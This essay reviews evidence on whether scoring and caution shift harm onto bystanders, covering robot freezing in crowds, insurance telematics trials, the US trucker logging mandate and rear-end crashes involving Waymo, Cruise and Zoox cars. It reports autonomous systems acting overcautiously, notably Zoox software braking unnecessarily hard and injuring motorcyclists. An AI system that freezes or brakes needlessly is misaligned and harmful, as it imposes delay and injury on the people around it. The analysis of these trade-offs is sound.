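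Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested robot planners over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. With about one person per square metre, their best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so its evasive manoeuvres did not make it safer. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably influenced the crowd, but the researchers tried to keep conditions the same for each planner.

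Driverless cars still hesitate, and *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) attributes this to software that predicts what other road users will do before it plans the car's own movements. A car that stops for no visible reason may therefore be unable to predict how others will respond to it, in which case removing its monitors would not get it moving.

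### A score can freeze a robot too

The planner in the cafeteria had no insurer, but someone still had to choose the penalty for a collision in its cost function. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, trace freezing to this kind of choice. Developers commonly program driverless cars to give way to pedestrians every time. Pedestrians learn that they can always step out, so the car stops for one after another. Predicting them more accurately would not help, because the car would still stop whenever it predicted that someone was about to step out.

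Their remedy is to let the car trade risk against delay. In their model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same spot, and each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. Each becomes more likely to give way as they get closer, but never certain to, so the pedestrian can't count on the car to stop. Soni and Fox tested this with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each crossed 20 times. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, and their behaviour fitted the model if they treated a conflict with the car as no worse than losing three seconds.

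That figure can't apply to a real collision. The car moved at 0.2 metres per second, with a passenger ready to cut the power, and Soni and Fox suggest that pedestrians were avoiding the car entering their personal space as well as a crash. They also did not compare the car with one that always gives way, so the experiment supports their account of pedestrians more than their solution to freezing. That solution also exposes pedestrians to a small risk to get the car moving.

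A robot can freeze both because its score leaves out bystanders and because it overestimates risk. In the earlier threshold example, the agent gains 1 by acting and is responsible for a harm of 100 if things go wrong, while bystanders lose 4 if it declines. Suppose the true risk is 0.2% but the agent's planner estimates 3%. The expected harm is then 3, which exceeds the gain of 1, so the agent stops. It would act if its estimate were accurate, because the expected harm would fall to 0.2. It would also act if its score counted the bystanders, because the total benefit of acting would rise to 5. If the planner estimated 8%, the expected harm would be 8, and only better prediction would work. According to *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), engineers already use both remedies. Some teach robots to recognise and avoid places where they are likely to freeze, while others change the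 rewards used in training.

Neither remedy is sure to help bystanders. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people work in pairs, building block towers around a small room while a robot moved among them. They tested five ways for the robot to handle people's movements, from ignoring them to planning for cooperation. People often failed to give way in return when the robot made room for them, and the cooperative methods did no better than simpler ones. When the robot got around more efficiently, it often made people less efficient and less comfortable, so a robot that never freezes may just be making other people wait.

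### When it is worth waiting

An agent can be right to hold back even when acting looks worthwhile, provided that it can learn something by waiting. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 10 but has a 0.5% chance of causing a permanent harm of 1,000. Acting now is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average. If the agent can wait at a cost of 2, find out whether the action is safe and proceed only if it is, waiting is worth 0.995 × 10 − 2 = 7.95. In general, waiting is better when

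*p*(*H* − *G*) > *w*

where *p* is the chance of harm, *H* its size, *G* the benefit of acting and *w* the cost of the delay. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open its option value. It depends heavily on whether anyone can repair the harm. If someone could put it right for 50, acting at once would be worth 9.75 and waiting would be a mistake.

This is a good argument for an AI agent that asks before it deletes a folder with no backup. The user loses a minute, and the agent learns whether she still needs the files. The argument is weaker for a robot frozen in a crowd. If the crowd is just as dense ten seconds later, the robot has lost time and gained no useful information. It is weaker still for a car in moving traffic, which has no neutral way to wait. An abrupt stop is itself an action, and the driver behind may hit the car before the delay yields any information.

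The argument also assumes that delay does no permanent harm. Suppose the agent is a car blocking a street, and an ambulance may be stuck behind it with a patient who will die because of the delay. If that death also counts as 1,000, a 0.3% chance of it is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. The car's sensors may not detect an ambulance in the queue, so its developers have to allow for the possibility in advance.

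A heart patient can die during surgery, but he can also permanently lose heart muscle while waiting for it. Ben-Shahar makes the same point about regulators, since a state's later approval of a tracking device doesn't help people who died on the roads while it was deciding. He concedes that he can't refute someone who fears an unknown disaster, because the danger is too vague to measure. But when both acting and waiting can do permanent harm, irreversibility isn't a reason to prefer either, and the choice has to depend only on how large and how likely each harm is.

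Even where waiting is best overall, it may burden one person to protect another. This is easier to justify when the delay only takes up people's time, because a company can compensate them for that, though it would first have to find out who they were.

### Where the views part

Four disagreements remain, and each needs different evidence.

- **Do scored agents reduce harm or shift it?** Much may depend on whether they can decline to act, as surgeons can. A driver with a telematics device usually still has to make the trip, so driving better is the obvious way to improve her score. The evidence has to include whatever the scored agents turn down.
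- **Does the caution cost other people more than it saves them?** London's results suggest that the same slow car can impose a delay and prevent an injury, so a study that measures only one of them could get even the sign wrong.
- **Is the score or the skill at fault?** A developer could find out by changing the penalty for a collision while keeping the prediction software the same, then doing the reverse, and counting unnecessary stops each time.
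- **Would a fuller score help?** It would help an agent that can see a safe way to act but has no reason to take it. It would do little for one that sees no safe way at all. The choice of measure matters as well: Stratton and colleagues recorded how quickly both people and robots reached their goals and averaged the two, but such an average can rise while the people get slower.

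## What monitored drivers did: insurance apps and truck logging devices

Insurers have scored millions of drivers, so driving is a good test of whether a narrow score shifts harm onto other people. These drivers mostly became more careful, which probably benefited the people around them. The main exception is American truckers who had to install electronic logbooks. The devices recorded their working hours, and the truckers kept more closely to the legal limits but seem to have driven more aggressively within them.

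### A randomised trial of feedback and rewards

An insurer has driving data only on customers who agree to share it, so it can't tell how they would have driven without a programme. In *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025), Ebert, McDonald and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting their own drivers across the United States through social media advertisements. A phone app recorded everyone's driving for six weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,449 drivers to four groups for the next 12 weeks.

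The app kept recording the control group's driving, but these drivers got no feedback or reward. Drivers in the other groups could earn up to $100 for driving safely overall. One group received weekly text messages about their speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use, similar to the feedback insurers give their customers. Drivers in another group were each given a weekly goal for one behaviour they scored badly on, and those in the last group chose their own behaviour and goal.

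The three versions worked about equally well. Compared with the control group, drivers reduced speeding by 11% to 13%, hard braking by 16% to 21% and rapid acceleration by 16% to 25%. The improvement lasted for another six weeks, when drivers received no feedback and could earn nothing.

The feedback was assigned at random, so the trial is strong evidence that the feedback and the money caused the change. It doesn't measure any effect of being recorded, because the app recorded the control group too. Joining a real programme could therefore change people's driving by more than the trial found.

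Phone use didn't improve. Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026) gives the researchers' explanation that the app graded it too generously. The average driver handled a phone 6% of the time and still got the equivalent of an A, so drivers probably worked on the behaviours where they had more to gain. The multitask model predicts this for a task that barely affects the reward. But drivers who were concentrating on their braking didn't start using their phones more.

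The trial didn't measure crashes, but Ebert estimates that enrolling every US driver in such a programme could prevent 300,000 crashes and 100,000 injuries a year, or about 5% of the national totals. The estimate assumes that drivers reduce their crash risk by about as much as they improve their scores. Ebert and colleagues explain that hard braking predicts crashes partly because it is a sign of other dangerous habits, such as tailgating. A driver's score will therefore improve more than her driving if she learns to brake more softly but still follows too closely.

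Less hard braking should still help the car behind, unless drivers avoid braking by driving through junctions where they should stop. Drivers who rushed through yellow lights would probably speed or accelerate rapidly more often, and both became rarer in the trial. This is only weak evidence against drivers running lights, because they can also do so at a steady 35 mph.

Other studies of driving behaviour mostly agree. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian and colleagues, 2019) found that an insurer's customers braked hard 21% less often after six months of monitoring. Their mileage didn't fall, which suggests that they were driving differently, not just less. In Australia, SIRA's *NSW Young Drivers Telematics Trial* randomly assigned some young drivers to get feedback through an app and a light in the car. Those drivers sped and braked harshly less than the others. An earlier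 randomised trial that Ebert and colleagues cite found an improvement in overall driving but not in speeding, hard braking or rapid acceleration separately, possibly because the trial was small.

### Fewer claims, but only for crashes the driver caused

Insurance claims reflect what matters to other people more closely than braking does. Jin and Vasserman had records for more than a million customers of one insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. Monitoring ended after the first six months, so they could compare each monitored driver's claims during that period with their claims afterwards. They then subtracted the change among unmonitored customers over the same periods, in case claims were rising or falling for everyone.

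Drivers made 23% fewer claims while the insurer was monitoring them. They had the device in the car for an average of only 142 days, and adjusting to a full six months gives a reduction of 29.5%. Jin and Vasserman repeated the comparison for later periods, when the insurer monitored nobody, and found no difference between the groups. This makes it less likely that the groups' claims would have changed differently even without monitoring.

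About 27% of drivers who started the programme dropped out, mostly during a grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. This could have left only the drivers who found it easy to improve. Jin and Vasserman counted the dropouts as unmonitored in their main analysis, and found a larger effect when they counted them as monitored.

Drivers who volunteer may be better able to change than drivers who don't, so monitoring everyone would probably have a smaller average effect. But if volunteers kept some of their better habits after the device was removed, as the drivers in the randomised trial did, the comparison understates how much they improved. Jin and Vasserman can't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that someone is watching.

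All of these are liability claims, so the result is the most direct evidence that scoring drivers protects other people. But it has a blind spot: when another car hits a monitored driver from behind, the claim normally goes to the other driver's insurer. (Crash reports for driverless cars do include such collisions.)

We can roughly estimate how much harm the blind spot would have to hide to cancel the benefit of monitoring. In Jin and Vasserman's data, 1,000 drivers make about 50 liability claims every six months, and monitoring prevented about nine claims per 1,000 drivers. Suppose a third of liability claims come from hitting the car in front. Each of those crashes also has a driver in front, so 1,000 typical drivers are hit from behind about 17 times. To cancel the benefit, monitored drivers would have to be hit about 26 times, an increase of more than half. That seems unlikely, since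 they also brake hard less often. A 10% increase is more plausible, and would offset about a fifth of the benefit without anyone noticing.

Lost time could matter more. The insurer paid an average of about $3,300 per liability claim, so nine fewer claims per 1,000 drivers saved about $30 per monitored driver over six months. If an hour of other people's time is worth $20, a driver who delays others by a total of half a minute a day would cancel that saving. The true break-even delay is higher, perhaps several times as high, because policies cap payouts and payouts don't cover everything a victim loses. But it is still small enough that studies of monitored drivers ought to measure delay, and none of the insurance studies did.

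### A count of everyone in fatal crashes

Reimers and Shiller avoided the problem of fault by using national records of fatal accidents from 1994 to 2014. Insurers introduced monitoring at different times in different states, and by comparing those states they found that each additional insurer to do so reduced the number of vehicles in fatal accidents by about 1.6%. The count includes every vehicle in the accident, whoever was to blame and whether or not an insurer monitored its driver. But a collision at a traffic light seldom kills anyone, so this measure would miss most of the crashes that needless braking might cause.

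Reimers and Shiller also looked at where cars were registered, because monitoring might begin in a state at about the same time as the state improves its roads. If Alabama cars have fewer fatal accidents in Texas after insurers start monitoring drivers in Alabama, better lighting on Alabama's highways can't be the reason. They still found a significant reduction in fatal accidents in the first few years after insurers introduced the programmes.

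The size of the effect is harder to accept. The average state had 2.88 monitoring programmes in 2014, so at 1.6% per programme the total reduction was about 4.6%. Surveys suggested that about 9% of drivers were enrolled. If all of the reduction came from them, they cut their risk of a fatal accident by about half.

Jin and Vasserman cite an industry estimate that monitoring covered less than 4% of the market in 2014. If so, enrolled drivers would have had to reduce their fatal accidents by at least 115%, which is impossible. The reduction is hard to explain even with 9% enrolled. Safer drivers are more likely to enrol, so they would have been in fewer than 9% of fatal accidents to begin with, and would have had to cut those accidents by more than half. If enrolled drivers became 30% safer, as Jin and Vasserman's claims data suggest, total fatal accidents should have fallen by at most 2.7%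 with 9% enrolled and 1.2% with 4% enrolled.

The dates may also be wrong. Jin and Vasserman, who studied one insurer's programme, report that Reimers and Shiller's data have it starting as much as four years too early in some states. They attribute the error to trials the insurer ran before the full launch, and say the dates came from public filings. But Reimers and Shiller's 2018 working paper lists other sources, including the insurers' own representatives, news articles and archived websites, so the objection may not apply to every date.

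Reimers and Shiller found the largest reductions in the first three years after a programme's recorded start, and little or no effect later. They suggest that drivers improved while insurers monitored them and then went back to their old habits. But if Jin and Vasserman are right that the recorded dates are years too early, insurers were monitoring hardly anyone when the largest reductions came, and something else must have caused most of them.

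Reimers and Shiller published the study in 2019 as *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance*. The abstract now describes the effect on fatal accidents only as "a meaningful impact", with no percentage. The study is some evidence that monitoring didn't make the roads deadlier for other people, but it is poor evidence for how many lives monitoring saves.

### Do drivers run lights to avoid a hard brake?

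A common complaint about telematics is that it encourages drivers to go through yellow lights. In Consumer Reports' *What You're Giving Up When You Let Your Car Insurer Track You*, Jake Fisher, who runs the magazine's car testing, warns that drivers might speed up at yellow lights for fear of losing their discounts. The magazine suggests they might also roll through stop signs. A Nationwide spokesman replied that the company was only asking drivers to pay attention and leave more room.

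Whether a driver faces this choice depends on her speed, her reaction time and the length of the yellow light. If she is travelling at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a steady rate *a*, she needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. If the yellow lasts *Y* seconds, she can reach the line before the light turns red from up to *vY* away. So she can always either stop gently enough or continue legally at the same speed when

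*t* + *v*/2*a* ≤ *Y*

If an insurer counts any braking above 8 mph per second as a hard brake, a driver at 35 mph who reacts in one second can stop within 50 metres without recording one. A 3.6-second yellow gives her time to cover 56 metres, so she can always either stop without a hard brake or reach the intersection before the light turns red. If she takes two seconds to react, she needs about 66 metres to stop. When the light turns yellow while she is between 56 and 66 metres away, she has to brake hard, speed up or run the red light.

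Consumer Reports found that many insurers set the threshold between 6 and 8 mph per second. The table shows how far a driver at 35 mph travels before stopping if she brakes exactly at the threshold. A stopping distance over 56 metres creates a possible conflict.

| Threshold for a hard brake | Reacts in 1 second | Reacts in 2 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 mph per second | 50 m | 66 m |
| 7 mph per second | 55 m | 70 m |
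| 6 mph per second | 61 m | 77 m |

The conflict is real but uncommon. At 35 mph, a car crosses the stretch between 56 and 66 metres in about 0.6 seconds. If the light turns yellow once every 90 seconds and the driver arrives at a random moment, the car will be in that stretch when the light changes on about one approach in 150. With the strictest threshold and a slow reaction, the figure is about one in 70. The true figures are probably higher, because real drivers don't brake at a steady rate and some will get a mark for a stop that is gentle on average.

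In the opening example, the driver was 100 feet (about 30 metres) from the line and would reach it in two seconds, while the light was still yellow. With a yellow of that length, she should keep going whether or not she has a device. But drivers seldom know exactly how long a yellow light lasts or how hard they are braking. A driver who has heard the device beep at ordinary stops may well start to avoid stops that would not count against her. When Consumer Reports tested the thresholds on a track, one of its drivers described slowing by 6.6 mph in a second as "just a typical stop".

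Some drivers say they have reacted this way. One told Torque News that Progressive's device chimed even when the family was driving cautiously, and that it encouraged them to rush through yellow lights. But no published study appears to have measured whether monitored drivers run more lights than other drivers, so the claim rests on anecdotes and expert opinion.

### What drivers did in simulators

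Tailgating would be another way for a score based on braking to backfire, and researchers have measured it. For *Real-time coaching programs for Manage-How-You-Drive insurance schemes*, Orsini, De Cet and colleagues had 74 people aged 20 to 33 drive a simulator three times, four weeks apart. On the second drive, a sound or a light signalled harsh or smooth braking and acceleration. The researchers told participants that their pay depended on how they drove, although everyone eventually got the full amount.

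Harsh events fell by 38% on the second drive and stayed low on the third, when there was no feedback. Drivers spent 32% of their following time less than two seconds behind the car ahead on the first drive, 29% on the second and 25% on the third, and only the fall by the third drive was significant. Those who had driven aggressively at first improved most, from 43% to 32% and then 28%. The researchers think drivers realised they could avoid harsh braking by leaving more room.

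This is encouraging, but everyone in the study received feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. People may also behave differently in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. The insurer Generali helped fund the work.

The same experiment contains weak evidence of overcaution. Average speed fell by 7% when the feedback was on, which would add about 50 seconds to the 11.5-kilometre route. Among the aggressive drivers, much of the change was less speeding, so any delay to the drivers behind them was largely justified. But the drivers who were already careful also slowed down, from 53.7 to 51.3 km/h, without a significant fall in either speeding or harsh events. On the third drive, with no feedback, they went back to 53.8 km/h, so the feedback was probably the cause.

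A careful driver who slows down this much adds about 36 seconds to the route. If another car is stuck behind her the whole way, its driver is delayed by the same amount, which is already more than the half-minute a day that would offset the saving in insurance payouts. But her gentler braking could make her easier to follow, and Orsini and colleagues didn't measure the effect on the cars behind.

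A Dutch simulator study, *In-car usage-based insurance feedback strategies* (2016), came closer to testing this situation. Thirty young drivers went through a village with traffic lights, with another car behind them for most of the way. They earned €0.0015 for each second of smooth, legal driving and lost 20 times as much, €0.03, for each second of speeding or harsh driving.

Each extra second of smooth driving paid a little more, so participants could earn more by crawling through the village. To prevent this, the researchers asked them to finish within six minutes. Average speed still fell from 40.8 to about 38.4 km/h when the rewards were on, while the time spent braking harshly fell by about 93%. The study doesn't report whether anyone ran a light, or how much time the car behind lost. Insurers don't normally pay by the second, so their customers have less reason to drive slowly, but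 a score that rewards only smoothness still gives them no reason to hurry.

### Driving where the device can't see

Some drivers respond to monitoring by changing where they drive. For *The public health implications of telematic technologies* (2020), Green, Romanovitch and colleagues interviewed 12 young drivers in the UK, six of whom had used telematics insurance. Some reported choosing rural roads that the device didn't cover, and one said this was to "enjoy the windy roads without getting picked up". This displacement puts the risk on other people who use those roads.

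Another driver walked into town because driving there lowered the score. That choice probably makes the town safer and less congested. Others had to drive to work in the rush hour and accepted the poor scores. The study had too few interviews to show how common any of this is, but it shows that the same device can lead to different kinds of avoidance, only some of which harm other people.

### Truckers who kept their hours and broke other rules

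The strongest evidence of displacement comes from American trucking. Federal rules limit truckers' working hours because tired drivers are dangerous. Truckers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. From 18 December 2017, nearly all had to use an electronic logging device instead. The government expected the change to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the logging-device mandate using about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate hardly affected them, and the researchers used eight of these carriers as a comparison group.

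The devices reduced hours violations, as intended. EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) gives the three researchers' early results. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. This fell to 8.0% after the mandate began and to 6.0% once strict enforcement began in April 2018.

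But truckers also committed more unsafe-driving violations, which include speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. The table compares average weekly numbers in roughly the first eight months of 2017 with the same months of 2018.

| Carrier | Unsafe-driving violations | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% (from 248 to 356 a week) | +11.6% |
| Carriers with two to six trucks | +18.6% | Similar rise |
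| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not significant |

Heavy Duty Trucking reports a 9% rise in crashes for carriers with two to 20 trucks. The published study, *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, reports only that crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. According to the University of Arkansas, where co-author Balthrop works, the study found that carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations and 26% more unsafe-driving violations.

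The likely explanation is that most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. Suppose a trucker used to drive 720 miles in 12 hours, at 60 mph, and record only 11 hours. If the device now limits him to 11 hours, he has to average more than 65 mph to go as far. He can also make up time by following more closely and overtaking more often. The device makes it harder for him to cheat on his hours but doesn't penalize him for driving this way.

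Monitoring shifted unsafe behavior from long hours to fast driving rather than making drivers overcautious, and other road users may have suffered as a result. The University of Arkansas notes that earlier research links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue. Even a small shift of this kind could therefore cancel the benefit of better-rested drivers.

The timing and the comparison group make it fairly likely that the mandate caused the change, but they don't prove it. Business differed between the two years, and a busy year could have put more trucks on the road or made drivers hurry. Scott, Balthrop and Miller adjusted for the total amount of freight, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, and still found no improvement in small carriers' crashes. These adjustments would not fully account for a busy year that put more pressure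 on small carriers than on large ones. The data also end less than nine months after the mandate began, so they don't show whether drivers later adapted.

The three researchers suggest making the rules on hours more flexible. Small carriers often have to wait while a customer loads or unloads the truck, whereas large carriers can leave a trailer and pick it up later. A driver who loses two hours at a warehouse may try to make up the time on the highway. If so, part of the risk to other road users comes from a delay that neither the driver nor the logging device can prevent.

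Steve Bryan, the chief executive of the trucking data firm Vigillo, disputed the findings on speeding but not those on crashes. He told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that speeding violations across the whole industry fell dramatically between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after. But Scott says in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* that speeding tickets went up for smaller carriers.

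Both studies could be right about different groups of drivers. Bryan looked at the whole industry, so a fall among large fleets could hide a rise among owner-operators. He also had no comparison group, and he compared a period that included the winter with one that ran from spring to late autumn. Scott, Balthrop and Miller compared the same months in two years, which controls better for the seasons.

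Bryan's explanation for the fall is that many carriers bought logging devices as part of larger telematics systems, which also report a truck's speed to the office. Drivers slow down when their employer can see how fast they are going. An owner-operator has no employer to check, so the same equipment would limit his hours but not his speed. This would explain why small carriers got worse while some fleets improved. It doesn't fully reconcile the two sets of figures, though. Bryan's account suggests that speeding at large carriers should have fallen, but Scott, Balthrop and Miller found that unsafe-driving violations there rose slightly.

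## Whether cautious driverless cars cause crashes behind them

US regulators have made driverless car companies report collisions regardless of who was at fault, so their crash reports, unlike insurers' liability records, show how often other drivers hit the cars from behind. In the early years of testing, other drivers ran into these cars far more often than they ran into each other. That no longer seems true of Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

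### The early test cars

Since 2014, California has required companies to report every crash involving a test car, however slight, and the miles their software drives each year. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) reviewed 256 of these crash reports from October 2014 to March 2020. In 73% of the crashes that happened while the software was driving, the test car was struck from behind.

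For comparison, Goodall used a study that put cameras and motion sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 American drivers between 2012 and 2014. The table shows struck-from-behind crashes per million miles.

| Vehicles | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test cars, all companies | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Test cars, Cruise (mostly central San Francisco) | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Test cars, Waymo (mostly suburban Mountain View) | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
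| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| Human drivers, dense urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

The test cars were hit from behind at almost five times the national rate for human drivers, but much of the gap comes from where the cars drove. Human drivers are also hit from behind about twice as often on commercial streets as on average. Waymo's rate is about a third higher than the human rate in business areas, a difference that could be due to chance. Cruise's rate is much harder to explain, but Goodall can't rule out the surroundings as the cause, because central San Francisco is among the densest places in the country and the human rate for urban areas is based on only about five crashes.

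Minor crashes can also distort the comparison. An earlier study by Favarò and colleagues, which Goodall criticises, compared 23.8 crashes per million miles for test cars with 2.0 for human drivers. The first figure included every scrape, while the second included only reported crashes. Goodall's human data are much better because the sensors also recorded small bumps. They may still have missed some, since a recording was kept only if the car moved sharply or the driver pressed a button. A gentle tap on a stationary car might not lead to either, but a company legally required to report crashes would probably log it.

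### Hit while standing still

When a car is hit from behind while still moving, sharp braking is the likely cause. If it has already stopped, the driver behind probably didn't expect it to stop there, or thought it would have moved off by then. Other drivers hit stationary driverless test cars from behind 8.9 times per million miles (6.7–11.4), compared with 1.8 (1.1–2.7) for human-driven cars in business areas. For moving cars, the rates were 8.4 and about 6.5, not a significant difference. Goodall concludes that if the driverless cars' behaviour contributed to these crashes, the cause was probably when and where they stopped rather than how sharply they braked.

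Right turns at red lights are a plausible example of caution leading to crashes from behind. Test cars came to a complete stop before turning, as the law requires, while many people roll through. The driver behind, watching for a gap in the traffic, may assume the car ahead has gone and drive into it. Many of the test cars were turning right when they were hit, but there are no comparable figures for human drivers.

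The conclusion fits Waymo better than Cruise. Waymo's cars were stationary in 37 of their 47 struck-from-behind crashes, but Cruise's were stationary in only 20 of 67. Other drivers hit moving Cruise cars from behind about 30 times per million miles, well above 18.3, the top of the interval for human drivers in dense urban areas. Sharp braking remains a good explanation for those crashes. It could also explain some of the crashes with stationary cars, because a car that brakes hard and gets hit a second after stopping counts as stationary.

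### Braking for things that aren't there

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, thinks sudden braking is a large part of the problem. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) describes her study of more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars between December 2021 and November 2023. In nearly half, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind, about twice the share among human drivers. About half of the crashes involved a car detecting an object that didn't exist, while 10% involved a failure to detect a real one. She advises people not to drive behind these cars.

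The share of crashes is a poor guide to how dangerous the cars are to follow. If a car almost never hits anything, most of its few crashes will be ones in which somebody hits it, so the share would rise even if it were hit no more often than before. The finding about nonexistent objects is more informative because it describes a specific fault, but it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs per mile.

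Zoox's driverless cars are the clearest case of caution injuring bystanders. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after two motorcyclists ran into Zoox cars that had braked suddenly. Both crashes happened in daylight and caused minor injuries. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox's cars contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

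In March 2025 Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles. Its filing said the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2025), the triggers included a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk and a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind. In the motorcyclist's case, the car braked because it predicted a collision, and the braking made a collision more likely.

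Zoox had corrected the software by November 2024, and NHTSA closed the case after seeing data showing that the hard braking had been resolved. The car's overcaution hurt other people, but a bad prediction apparently caused it. Monitoring helped end the problem, because the investigation began with a review of crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. Zoox did not have to report one of the four collisions, so the reports alone would not have revealed the full extent of the problem.

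### How often people hit Waymo's cars now

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash in the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. The figure was 14% for crashes in which the driverless car was stationary.

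They then compared Waymo's cars, which had driven about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, with human drivers in the same urban areas. Both sets of figures exclude motorways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
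| Hit the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

The two middle rows cover crashes between two vehicles. The human rates there are equal because each such crash has one car in front and one behind. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 13 times and hit another vehicle only twice. The best estimate is that people run into a Waymo 40% less often than they run into an ordinary car, although the uncertainty interval narrowly includes no difference.

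This rate of 0.26 is far below the 10.4 that Goodall calculated for Waymo's test cars, but Goodall counted every crash, however minor. Teoh and colleagues counted only the more serious ones, about a fifth of the front-to-rear crashes in the federal data. That difference would account for a fivefold drop. The actual drop is fortyfold, so Waymo's cars probably did become less likely to be hit, though they had also moved to different streets.

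Waymo's own figures cover more miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types and compares each with police data. Waymo has continued the comparison on its website, adjusting the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people don't report. Over 170.7 million miles to December 2025, it counted 57 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, 44% fewer than the roughly 102 that human drivers would have had. The count is small, but its 95% interval, allowing only for chance, is roughly 43 to 74, well below 102.

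Waymo has fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than human drivers, even though these make up about 47% of its injury crashes and only 15% of theirs. A reader who compared only the shares would overestimate Waymo's risk of rear-end crashes.

The total of 57 includes crashes in which the Waymo was the car behind. If the split was the same as in Teoh and colleagues' data, where the Waymo was in front in 13 of 15 cases, other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind in about 49 of the 57. Human drivers would be in front in about half of their 102 crashes, or 51. On this estimate, other drivers hit Waymos from behind in injury crashes about as often as they hit human-driven cars, and nearly all of the 44% reduction comes from Waymos hitting the car in front less often. The estimate is rough because it applies a ratio from 15 crashes of all severities to injury crashes alone.

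Matching the rate at which human drivers are hit from behind may also be too low a standard. People often brake late because they were following too closely or looking at a phone, which makes them more likely to be hit. An attentive driverless car that keeps its distance should be hit less often. If it isn't, needless stops may be offsetting part of its advantage. To find out, researchers would have to compare the car with a version that makes fewer needless stops.

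Two features of the data favour Waymo. Nearly half of its cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. This probably doesn't explain the whole reduction in front-to-rear crashes, because those in which an airbag opened in either vehicle also fell by 41%, from an expected 35 to 21. The second, which is harder to correct for, is that Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash doesn't count. Police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, but the omission matters more for a car that stops where others don't expect it to.

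Waymo's liability claims are weak evidence about whether its cars' stops cause crashes behind them, because these claims have the same limitation as insured drivers' claims. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Di Lillo and others of Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles, and report that its results agree with their own.

### When more rear-end crashes are worth having

Cautious driverless cars can make the roads safer even if they are hit from behind more often. Suppose that over a certain distance, ordinary cars are hit from behind 40 times and have 20 crashes at junctions, while cautious driverless cars are hit from behind 80 times and have only five crashes at junctions. If each junction crash costs $100,000, whether the driverless cars lower the total cost of crashes depends on the cost of a rear-end crash.

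| Cost of each rear-end crash | Total for ordinary cars | Total for cautious cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | $2.4 million | $1.3 million |
| $50,000 | $4.0 million | $4.5 million |

The cautious cars have 40 more rear-end crashes and 15 fewer junction crashes. The drop in junction crashes saves $1.5 million, so the cars reduce total crash costs as long as a rear-end crash costs less than $37,500. Even then, rear-end crashes cost twice as much in total as before, and some of that cost falls on drivers who would not otherwise have crashed.

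On city streets, most rear-end crashes with driverless cars probably do little harm. Waymo estimates that in 43% of its crashes with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Goodall points out that many minor crashes may be preferable to a few severe ones. Waymo had about 500 fewer injury crashes of other types than human drivers would have had, so even if needless stops caused all 57 of its front-to-rear injury crashes, it still had far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have had.

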